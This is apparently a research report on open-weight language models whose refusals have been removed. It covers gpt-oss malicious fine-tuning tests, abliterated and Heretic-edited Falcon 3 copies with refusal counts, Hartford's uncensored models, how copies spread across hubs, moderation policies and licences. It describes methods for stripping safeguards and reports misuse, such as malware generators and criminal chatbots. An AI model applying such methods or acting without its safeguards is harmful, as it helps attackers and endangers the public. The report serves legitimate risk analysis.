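Refusals may not last, so a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. Tests of the released version do not show this. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human experts.

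Wallace and colleagues designed their test around an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the refusals from gpt-oss, then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. The biology training used a web browser and specialist data, and the cybersecurity training used hacking exercises. They published only an outline of the approach and kept the altered weights private.

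The team compared the result with other models to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow. In OpenAI's own tests, the altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, that threshold means meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. The altered model was generally stronger than the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, though on most biology tests at least one of them already came close to the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available, and published the weights.

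The team acknowledges that it gave gpt-oss intensive extra training but tested the rival open models without any, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, though it ran some of the tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit. In those tests, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

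Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model for which the developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since done one for Inkling, its first model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face when it launched in July 2026. Thinking Machines had trained versions of Inkling and a smaller sibling to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking. It found that they gave an attacker no help beyond what existing open models offered. The company still says developers cannot treat refusal as a durable safeguard.

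A reassuring test result holds only for the methods the testers tried, and someone may later find a better method or connect the model to more powerful tools. Comparing a new model with existing ones is also a weak test, because each release raises the baseline developers use to judge the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

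Tse and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's full weights only if the risk remains broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously retrained versions too. Otherwise, they recommend restricting access or widening it in stages. Z.AI widened access to GLM-5.3 in stages, giving it first to vetted security partners and then to a broader group of users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. For models well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues consider simplified testing and industry self-regulation sufficient.

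## The Falcon derivatives on record and the search for Jais ones

Developers have made Falcon models without refusals in two ways. In 2023 the independent developer Eric Hartford trained Falcon base models on conversations with the refusals filtered out. From about December 2024, other developers removed refusals from TII's finished Falcon 3 chat models.

Falcon accounts for very little of the activity in this field. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (published sets of files) related to removing refusals, from January 2024 to March 2026. Only about 1% of the altered models, or around 120 repositories including repackaged copies, came from originals made outside the West and China, in countries such as the UAE and South Korea. The study starts too late to include Hartford's Falcon models.

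### Hartford's Falcon models

Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon in 7B and 40B versions in 2023. By September, a commenter on the technology news forum Slashdot was running a quantised copy of the 40B version and described it as Apache-licensed.

The name comes from WizardLM, an existing chat model whose training examples Hartford reused. In *Uncensored Models*, an essay about sibling models built from Meta's LLaMA, Hartford explains that ChatGPT had written the answers in WizardLM's training examples and had sometimes refused. Hartford deleted as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible, then trained a base model on the rest. The Falcon versions did not use TII's Instruct models.

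Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for either version. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI* describes how the LLaMA-based 7B sibling responded to a request for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. ChatGPT declined the same request. Hartford's model complied but muddled it, suggesting picking up "undocumented individuals" at work and sending them to detention facilities. This was a single prompt, though, and the sibling has a different base model.

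Hartford argued for uncensored models because open chat models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so inherited OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse. Hartford thought these decisions reflected American popular culture, American law and a progressive political outlook, and that other countries and groups, from Republicans to Muslims, deserved models of their own. Hartford proposed "composable alignment", in which developers would publish a chat model that follows instructions and refuses nothing, and users would add whatever restrictions they wanted as a separate layer.

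Hartford also gives more everyday reasons. A novelist may need a villain to do something appalling, a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to build one, and people expect their own computers to do what they ask. But Hartford accepts that refusals are good in popular public services.

The main difficulty with composable alignment is that users can skip the extra layer. Someone who wants a model to write scam messages will download the unrestricted version and add nothing to it. 10a Labs examined 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest category overall, and Dolphin, another of Hartford's model families,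 powered 30% of the projects. A language model made these classifications without a human check, so the 25% is rough, but it suggests that a substantial minority of developers want uncensored models for harmful purposes.

Hartford's filtering also involved political choices. One commenter on the essay asked how anyone could identify biased answers without introducing their own bias. And a group that wants a model with its own norms does not need to start from an unrestricted one. The first Jais chat model, for example, learned regional restrictions and how to follow instructions at the same time.

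Hartford tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, "just like you are responsible for whatever you do with a knife". This is a reasonable principle, but enforcing it requires identifying the user, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer. A chatbot can also do harm on a scale that a knife can't. In a July 2023 New York Times article summarised by the First Amendment Coalition, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that people could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to spread a particular lie in endless variations that sound like real people. Even a model as weak as the early Falcons may be good enough for that.

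In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford later published a counter-argument that GPT-4 wrote on request. Hartford saw some validity in both sides but called the original argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

### Edited versions of Falcon 3

TII launched Falcon 3 in December 2024, and huihui-ai published an altered version, *Falcon3-3B-Instruct-abliterated*, in about the same month. The same developer published *Falcon3-7B-Instruct-abliterated* and *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated*. On Ollama, huihui_ai's *falcon3-abliterated* offers all three sizes and a 1B version. All of them start from TII's Instruct models, so in these cases an outsider removed refusals that TII had trained into the weights.

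huihui-ai made the models by abliteration. It calls the result "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and warns that the model may return an empty reply. It gives no other purpose and no refusal figures. The pages for the 3B and 7B versions list the licence as "falcon-llm-license". Falcon was a small part of huihui-ai's work. 10a Labs attributes 192 original uncensored models to the developer, 61% of them based on Chinese models.

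Another developer later trained the edited 10B model further, first on a general dataset of better and worse answers and then on one chosen to remove more refusals. The second step suggests that huihui-ai's edit had left some refusals in place. The developer reports that the new model never refuses if the user prompts it correctly, but gives no count of refusals. The model's licence label is Apache 2.0.

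The only refusal counts on record for a Falcon derivative are for a separate edit of the 3B model. ChiKoi7's page *Falcon3-3B-Instruct-Heretic-GGUF* describes a version made with Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic before November 2025, so this one probably dates from then or later. The page gives the licence as version 2.0 of TII's Falcon LLM licence.

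ChiKoi7 gave the original and altered models 100 harmful prompts in each of the four languages that Falcon 3 supports. The table shows how many prompts each model refused, and the last column shows how much the edit changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

| Language | Original refused | Altered refused | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 11 | 0.040 |
| French | 86 | 7 | 0.065 |
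| Spanish | 96 | 14 | 0.039 |
| Portuguese | 81 | 4 | 0.052 |

KL divergence measures how much the altered model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. It is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*) over all possible next tokens, where *P* is the probability the original model gives a token and *Q* is the probability the altered model gives it. If the probabilities are identical, the divergence is zero. If the original model gave two words 50% each and the altered model gave them 64% and 36%, it would be about 0.04. The edit therefore changed ordinary predictions only slightly, though this measure doesn't test whether the model's answers are still correct.

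TII mentions safety data in its account of Falcon 3 but does not describe its effect, which these counts help to show. The original 3B model refused all 100 English prompts and at least 81 in every other language, so TII's training had clearly worked on requests of this kind, and the edit changed the model's behaviour a great deal. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The altered Falcon complied with 89% in English and more in French and Portuguese, although the two sets of requests were different.

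The exact figures are less certain. With 100 prompts, a count of 11 is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 6% to 19%. The maker of the altered model ran the tests, using the same program that had made the edit. For French, Spanish and Portuguese, the program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain words or phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". A reply that warned the user and then helped would count as a refusal, while an evasive reply without those words would count as compliance. These errors could hardly explain a drop from 100 to 11, but they could explain much of the variation between languages. ChiKoi7 did not test Arabic.

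### Falcon 180B and the newer designs

The closest known case for Falcon 180B is a general-purpose chat model that its maker does not call uncensored. jondurbin's page *airoboros 180b 2.2.1* describes an experimental fine-tune of TII's base model on data generated mostly by GPT-4. The model emphasises following instructions, with examples that include summarising, coding and role play. The page gives no refusal figures, so it is unclear how the model responds to harmful requests, and nothing on the page shows an intent to make an uncensored derivative. The licence label is "falcon-180b-tii-license-1.0".

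The model was online by 26 October 2023, when ehartford (2023) congratulated its maker in *Amazing!*, a comment on the model's page, and called fine-tuning a 180B model "no small feat". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid the costs. Few hobbyists could fund such a project themselves, which may be one reason Falcon 180B has attracted so few modified versions.

Three web searches for altered versions of Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R found none with refusals removed. They found ordinary quantised copies, such as s3dev-ai's *Falcon-H1R-7B-gguf*, and a third-party fine-tune called Falcon-H1-7B-FORGE-v2, whose name doesn't indicate whether refusals were removed. The searches did not use the name Falcon Mamba, so the absence of an altered version of that model from this list is only weak evidence that none exists.

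### The search for an uncensored Jais

Two web searches for Jais models with their refusals removed found only the developers' own pages and ordinary quantised copies. One search combined "Jais" with "abliterated" and "uncensored". The other combined "Jais-2-8B-Chat" with the same two words plus "heretic" and "decensored", which makers of such models often put in their titles.

Several of these copies come from established repackagers. Quant Factory's *jais-adapted-7b-chat-GGUF* is a compressed copy of a Jais chat model built on Llama 2. mradermacher's *jais-adapted-70b-i1-GGUF* contains the 70B base model from the same Llama 2-based group, and its *jais-family-2p7b-chat-i1-GGUF* contains a small chat model that the Jais team trained from scratch. mradermacher also repackages more uncensored models than anyone else in 10a Labs' data, so it would probably have copied a well-known uncensored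 Jais if one existed, and the searches would have been more likely to find it.

The result is still weak evidence that no uncensored Jais exists. The searches did not cover Ollama, Hugging Face's internal search, Arabic search terms or the 30B Jais by name. They would also miss a model that someone altered privately or published under an uninformative name. For example, fne's *Jais-70b* is a third-party upload with 70.6 billion parameters, a licence labelled "airev-model-license" and no description. Nothing about it suggests that anyone removed its refusals, but the page does not rule it out. The searches show at most that an uncensored Jais is absent or obscure, whereas uncensored versions of Falcon 3 are easy to find.

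### Possible reasons for the difference

The early Jais models are awkward to run and modify. Inception warns that the 13B chat model needs custom code to run. On the discussion page for inception42's *jais-13b*, users reported compatibility problems and asked for versions for Ollama and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. One user proposed a change to enable a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. Falcon 3, by contrast, uses the same standard format as Meta's Llama, so tools written for Llama need little or no adjustment.

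An unusual architecture probably discouraged people from altering the original 13B and 30B Jais models, and it might help explain why no altered Falcon-H1 turned up, since that family combines two designs. But it can't explain every case. The Jais models adapted from Llama 2 use the Llama format and have been available since 2024, and Hartford fine-tuned the 2023 Falcon models even though they had a design of their own.

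Low demand is a poor explanation for the apparent lack of uncensored Jais 2 derivatives. The 8B chat model has had thousands of downloads in a month, while huihui-ai's altered Falcon 3 10B had 71. One interested person can produce a derivative, and 61% of producers in 10a Labs' data published just one uncensored model. Demand may matter more for the older 30B chat models, which had only 62 and 33 downloads on a list from May 2026. They are also much larger than the models people usually alter. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

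Inception42 has published scores that help test whether poor English or better alternatives put people off. The table's first two columns show the percentage of prompts for which a model followed every instruction, such as a length limit. The last column is an overall score for Arabic writing.

| Model | English instructions | Arabic instructions | Arabic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 63.1 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
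| Jais family 6.7B | 26.7 | 22.5 | 41.0 |
| Jais adapted 7B | 36.9 | 22.5 | 39.4 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 77.1 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 39.9 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.9 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3 | 48.5 | 51.7 |

The older Jais models followed English instructions badly, which would have made them unattractive to the mostly English-speaking community that alters models. Jais 2 8B is much better, beating Qwen2.5 7B and coming close to Llama 3.1 8B, both from families that people alter very often. Falcon-H1 7B has the highest English score in the table, but the searches found no altered version of it, so good English is not enough to attract attention.

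The most plausible explanation seems to be that Arabic speakers have easier alternatives. Qwen3 8B follows Arabic instructions slightly better than Jais 2 8B, and Gemma 2 9B is not far behind Qwen3 in Arabic writing. Both belong to families with many uncensored versions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, most commonly Llama, Mistral and Qwen2. It sorted them by architecture, so an altered Falcon 3 or adapted Jais would probably count as a Llama. Someone who wants an unrestricted Arabic chatbot can therefore download one of these models instead of Jais, but they would lose some quality, because Jais 2 scores well above all the alternatives in the table for Arabic writing.

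This explanation depends on uncensored versions of Qwen and Gemma also complying in Arabic. ChiKoi7's single edit reduced refusals in four European languages, so the effect may well carry over to Arabic, but the Falcon test doesn't show that. There is also no direct evidence of what producers were thinking. A search for uncensored versions of other Arabic models, such as Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar, would help test the explanation. If easier alternatives are the reason, these versions should also be rare, but if they are common, the cause is more likely to be specific to Jais.

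In March 2026, users had to share their contact details to download quantised copies of Jais 2 from the page *GGUF Weights for Jais-2-8B-Chat*. This small obstacle probably made little difference. Meta has required similar information for Llama, yet Llama is the most frequently altered Western model family in 10a Labs' data.

None of these explanations rules out uncensored Jais models in the future. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. One user, MuXodious, altered models from 72 families in 79 days. At that pace, people will probably alter less popular models too, and the Jais models in Llama's format would be among the easiest.

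## How altered copies spread across model hubs

A model without refusals usually reaches the public in two steps. A producer removes the refusals and uploads the full-size weights to a model hub. A redistributor then compresses the weights, converts them to a format that suits home computers and uploads the result from another account. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed models. Falcon 3 went through both steps within weeks of its release.

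### Falcon 3 from TII to Ollama

TII published the Falcon 3 chat models in December 2024, and huihui-ai soon uploaded versions edited to suppress refusals. Around the turn of the year, bartowski's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct-abliterated-GGUF* offered the altered 1B model in 22 versions. They range from 727 megabytes to 3.34 gigabytes, with the largest keeping two bytes per weight, and users pick the one that fits their computer's memory. mradermacher's separate repository of the same name contains 12 versions. Both names follow huihui-ai's pattern, so huihui-ai's altered 1B model is very probably the source.

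Triangle104's *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated-Q6_K-GGUF* contains a single 8.46-gigabyte version of the 10B model. Its tags indicate that Triangle104 made it with an automated conversion service on Hugging Face, so this step took little skill. All three redistributors kept the Falcon licence label and tagged their copies "abliterated" and "uncensored", so they are easy to find by searching for those words.

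huihui_ai uploaded compressed versions to Ollama itself instead of leaving that to a redistributor, with default downloads of 1.1 to 6.3 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the 10B model would take up about 20 gigabytes, too much for most laptops, but many laptops can run the 6.3-gigabyte version.

Hartford's uncensored Falcon 40B had spread in the same way in 2023. TheBloke published a four-bit copy, *Eric Hartford's WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40B GPTQ*, and reproduced Hartford's model card, including the warning that the model has no guardrails. Standard software did not yet support Falcon, so TheBloke also included two program files from TII's Falcon repository. The copy therefore did not need either TII's or Hartford's repository to stay online.

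### What the download counts leave out

The known download figures for the altered Falcon 3 models are small. huihui-ai's 10B version had 71 downloads on Hugging Face in one month. The Ollama listing, which covers all four sizes, had 1,711 downloads in total by 2026, at least a year after its last update, for an average of no more than about 140 a month.

Download counts do not show how many people use the models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, explains that Hugging Face counts downloads for a whole repository and does not publish them by user. One person who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it again on each one, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers from that copy. No download figure was available for 837 of the 8,608 repositories in the study.

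At least three known redistributors host the altered Falcons on Hugging Face, each with its own count, so 71 is only part of the monthly total. Even several times that number would be tiny for this field. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists 585 "likes" for Hartford's LLaMA-based WizardLM-13B-Uncensored alone, while the three Falcon 3 copies had one like in total soon after publication.

### How many copies exist

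Three studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, and compressed copies make up a large part of each total. 10a Labs searched for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through the uploads of 15 prolific producers. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, 30% of which were rejected as false matches. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets.

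The study counted 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals, or about 2.4 each, but a few producers' originals account for many of the copies. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The average for everyone else's originals is 1.9. The study counts repositories, so bartowski's 22 versions of Falcon 3 1B would count as a single copy. All the totals are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand.

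*Consiglieres in the Shadow* relied less on what uploaders write. It collected 17,104 models up to July 2025 and mapped which models and data each was made from. A program was given 1,218 models described as uncensored and the same number described as safety-trained. It then classified the remaining models, partly by how they were related to others. A model made from an uncensored one, for example, was probably uncensored too. The program labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, about 75% of which were compressed copies.

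This method can find an altered model whose page never mentions refusals. It also picks up models that nobody altered, such as the base version of Mistral 7B, which its developer never trained to refuse. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J releases from the original developers. These seven account for about 40% of all downloads recorded in the study, so its download totals greatly overstate the demand for uncensored derivatives.

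Sokhansanj searched by keyword and found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models with their refusals intact. The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Sokhansanj's figures also raise doubts about how much the copies matter. About 48% of the repositories showed signs of compression, but these accounted for only 10% of the recorded downloads. 10a Labs, by contrast, argues that redistributors turn a published model into one that people can readily use. Its evidence is that 43% of the applications it found on GitHub, a code-sharing site, mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The two results are compatible if many people get their compressed models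 from Ollama, whose downloads Sokhansanj did not count. It is also possible that most compressed copies on Hugging Face attract few users, as seems to be the case for Falcon 3.

None of the three studies gives a separate total for Falcon or Jais. The nearest figure is from 10a Labs, which puts altered models from outside the West and China at 1%, but it is unclear what total this is a percentage of. It would be about 120 repositories out of the whole collection of 12,360, but only about 35 out of the original uncensored models. The study puts models of unknown origin at 4% in the same breakdown but at 6.3% of the whole collection elsewhere, which suggests that the breakdown uses a smaller total. Falcon could account for anything from a handful of the models in that 1% to most of them.

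### Whether the copies still comply

The loss of precision from compression could in principle bring back some refusals or break the model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested this by giving each model in a sample 55 harmful prompts in categories such as fraud, malware and child abuse. The table compares altered models with the models they came from by the percentage of replies that contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases.

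| How the uncensored model was made | Uncensored model | Model it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 77.6 | 20.6 |
| Abliteration | 68.0 | 12.5 |
| Merging several models | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| Compression | 68.1 | 71.9 |

Compression changed little in the models in the last row, which were already uncensored and remained so. With only 12 models for each method, the differences between methods could easily be chance, but the two large jumps in the first rows are hard to explain that way. A redistributor's copy of an altered Falcon 3 would probably also keep the altered behaviour.

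Across the sample, uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts and safety-trained models answered 23%. Because refusal phrases are an unreliable guide, the researchers also had two language models rate how harmful each reply was, from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged above 4 and the safety-trained models below 2.

Sokhansanj found a similar result with different prompts and a stricter judge. Twenty altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. 10a Labs cites a figure of 74.1%, which comes from an earlier version of the article. GPT-5 classified the replies, and its compliant and non-compliant labels matched Sokhansanj's on 299 of 300 samples. Nonsensical replies counted as non-compliant.

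Sokhansanj picked the 20 models from the leading candidates in the main families, favouring large and recent ones, so the average may not hold for a small, older model like the altered Falcon 3. Results varied a good deal, and one unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests. Sokhansanj found no clear link between a model's size and how often it complied, so smaller models can be just as unrestricted as large ones, though their answers may be worse.

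### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

A hub stores each account's files separately. If huihui-ai deleted its altered Falcon 3 1B, the copies from bartowski and mradermacher would still work, because each contains the complete weights. Deleting those too would not affect the Ollama listing, which another company hosts, or the copies people have already downloaded.

Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face between March and September 2026, along with all its models. 10a Labs does not say who removed the account or why. It writes that the copies persist elsewhere, but it did not count how many of the 936 were still available from other accounts, so this case does not test that claim. Ollama did offer another compressed version of the altered Falcon 3 10B.

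10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Removing all three would still leave nearly 4,000 copies and the originals, and anyone could make replacements with automated tools. Removal might have a greater effect on obscure models, which fewer people copy. The account mradermacher alone made 36% of the copies and takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far. If it closed, people looking for a compressed version of a little-known altered model might have to make one themselves.

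*Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched five other hubs by author and model name for the uncensored models it had found on Hugging Face, and located 3,826 of them, or 33%. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope, where the model cards gave Hugging Face as the source. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenCSG and another hub, WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

Bans can also push models from one hub to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, came under pressure from payment processors and banned models that imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The community around image generators is different from the one around language models and probably more determined, but the files are just as easy to copy.

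Some developers are preparing for a similar ban on uncensored language models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the abliteration program Heretic, is working to keep it available if hubs take altered models down, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). With such a program, users can make an uncensored model from any original that is still online, without needing an existing uncensored copy. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

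### What people do with uncensored models

Most use of uncensored models leaves no public trace. Researchers can examine the applications people build around these models, but the two studies of such applications differ on how many are malicious.

10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 GitHub applications as malicious. In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals read through 229 applications and classed only 14, or 6%, as malicious. The researchers describe 11 of the 14 as "not safe for work" role-play, including one that imitates Hitler, and the other three as similar storytelling. Most of the remaining applications ran locally and had harmless purposes. 10a Labs covered more recent applications and searched for them by purpose as well as by model name, which may have brought in more hacking tools. It also relied on a language model to classify them. The true share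 is uncertain, but it seems safe to say that malicious applications are a minority of those published openly.

Among the malicious applications, 10a Labs found nine dedicated malware generators. It also describes a user who published two hacking tools built on one of Hartford's Dolphin models. The 1,643 applications had an average of only seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), or about 11,600 in total.

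Commercial websites probably reach more people. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 that ran on models it classified as uncensored. One of these sites, Muah.AI, offers erotic role-play and has more than 14,000 active users, some of whom have shared scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Its rules forbid this, but users look for ways around them. The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and 32 of them concerned uncensored models. In some of those 32, experienced users explained to others how to build their own criminal chatbots.

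Evidence of individual misuse is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was told about Heretic. The report also mentions legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for law enforcement.

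None of the applications or incidents that these sources describe individually involves Falcon or Jais. There could still be such cases among the 109 applications in 10a Labs' data that use huihui-ai's models, since 10a Labs does not identify the original models behind them. But Falcon's low download figures and the age of its altered versions make it an unlikely choice. 10a Labs attributes the growth in applications largely to easy access through Ollama, where Dolphin is available by default. The altered Falcon 3 is also on Ollama, under huihui_ai's account, but has found few users, so easy installation is evidently not enough to make a model popular.

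### The hubs' rules and how far they apply them

Hugging Face does not appear to ban models simply because they lack refusals. Its content policy, dated April 2025 and still in place in October 2026, forbids illegal content and all sexual material involving minors, according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a further ban on content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* reports that Hugging Face reserves the right to act against new kinds of risk that the policy does not list.

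One clause requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face could read this broadly enough to cover uncensored models, since deliberately removing a model's refusals arguably does the opposite. However, ConductAtlas' label for the clause refers to Australian users, so the clause may not apply everywhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats uploading uncensored models as a violation of the content policy in general. Hugging Face's conduct does not support that reading, since thousands of repositories with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names remain online.

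The hub can remove a model, suspend the account or, according to ConductAtlas, "unrank" the content, which presumably makes it harder to find. Users can appeal. A milder measure is the "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which puts a click-through warning in front of a repository. Staff sometimes ask for it publicly, as no-mad did in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Only 16.5% of the models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified as uncensored carried the label. It was not among the tags on bartowski's, mradermacher's or Triangle104's pages for the altered Falcon 3. Hugging Face did mark every file on those pages "Safe", but this refers to scans for malicious code, not to what the model writes.

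Much of the enforcement depends on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion on its page, so anyone, including the uploader, can see the complaint. This is transparent, but it may discourage people from reporting a popular account.

Hugging Face has been slow to act even where its rules are clear. Its policy prohibits sexual content made without a person's consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found prolific uploaders of celebrity deepfake models whose accounts were still active at publication. A spokesperson replied that the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests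 to image tools on the site and found that 73% were sexual, most of them attempts to undress or sexualise someone. Hugging Face is unlikely to give higher priority to altered text models that break no explicit rule.

Access gates like the one on Falcon 180B add little control because, as Sokhansanj points out, third parties who host a copy do not necessarily impose the same requirements.

Ollama's rules are shorter and vaguer. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) requires lawful use and forbids users to "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content". It does not mention uncensored models or specify whether a model's weights can count as harmful content. Ollama may suspend accounts that break the terms, but a page describing the altered Falcon 3 as an "uncensored version" was still online in 2026.

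Both hubs also remove material that infringes copyright, so a developer such as TII can seek a takedown without showing that a model is dangerous, provided its licence supports the claim. On Hugging Face, the uploader can contest the takedown notice, and the developer then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Each notice would cover only the copies it identifies, so the developer would have to find the others and repeat the process on every hub.

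## What the licences allowed and forbade

Whether TII or Inception can object to an uncensored derivative depends first on the original model's licence. TII's Falcon licences all allow people to alter the models, and none mentions refusals. But from Falcon 180B onwards, TII has forbidden certain harmful uses and required anyone who passes a model on to impose the same restrictions. Inception released Jais with no clearly binding limits on use, although Meta's terms probably apply to the Jais models built on Llama 2.

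### From royalties to Apache 2.0

TII (2023) first released Falcon 7B and 40B under a licence that required companies to apply for permission to earn money from either model. Unless TII set a different rate, a company then owed 10% of the revenue it made from the model above $1 million a year. A company that made $3 million from the model in a year would have owed $200,000.

Non-commercial users could change the models and share the results free of charge. They had to publish any derivative under the same unchanged licence and make its "Source" version available, which by TII's definition included the training data. The licence also counted a model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative. TII could have refused permission for a commercial uncensored Falcon, but because the licence did not list forbidden uses, it gave TII no grounds to object to the output of a non-commercial one.

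TII soon moved both models to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material for any purpose. Its main conditions are that people who redistribute the material include the licence text, keep existing notices and mark any files they changed. They can put their own changes under different terms.

### The restrictions that came with Falcon 180B

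For Falcon 180B, TII went back to writing its own licence, which required users to comply with TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). The policy forbade four uses.

The licence also required written permission from TII to offer Falcon 180B or a derivative to other developers through an API. A company could run the model inside a finished product, such as a customer service app, without permission. Someone with an uncensored Falcon 180B could therefore publish the weights or build a chatbot website on them, but could not sell API access without that permission.

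TII evidently wanted the hosting restriction to bind each new recipient of the model. The redistribution clause requires people to pass on the hosting restrictions, but it cites Section 8, which covers trademarks, instead of Section 9, which contains the hosting rules. This is probably a numbering mistake, though a redistributor could cite it in a dispute.

TII (2024) dropped the hosting restriction from the licences for Falcon 2 11B in May, Falcon Mamba 7B in August and Falcon 3 in December, and kept most of the other terms word for word. The restriction had been the only term that let TII vet a user in advance. The December licence covers any model TII attaches it to, so TII can reuse it for later releases.

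### Whether Falcon is open source

TII described its models as "open source or open access", and Falcon 180B as open access. Alek Tarkowski criticised this in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece for Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy. He wrote that open access usually refers to academic publishing, and that the limits on use and hosting put Falcon 180B outside the accepted definition of open source. That definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, does not let a licence exclude any field of use, so even a ban on harassment disqualifies a model.

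Tarkowski was much more critical of the hosting restriction than of the limits on harmful use, which he considered a valuable way to address some of the risks of AI. TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was offering the model to its own customers, so Open Future concluded that the restriction could be seen as protecting Amazon's position. However, the arrangement between TII and Amazon was not public, and Amazon may have had the separate licence that TII's terms provide for.

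In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one disappointed user asked whether the larger model had to keep the smaller one's Apache licence. Another replied that it did not, because TII owned both models and could license a new one however it liked. TII could not take back what it had already licensed, so Falcon 7B and 40B remain available without any use policy.

A licence that forbids harmful uses does not meet the open-source definition. TII chose to forbid such uses of its later models, while the Jais partners released theirs under an open-source licence.

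### Jais and the terms it may inherit from Meta

Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* puts all 20 models released in 2024 under Apache 2.0. The card also prohibits illegal use and lists purposes the models should not be used for, including hate speech, misinformation and illegal activity. Apache 2.0 contains none of these restrictions. Inception could argue that people accept the card by using the model. But the card refers readers to the Apache text for the permissions and limitations, so a court might well treat the list as advice.

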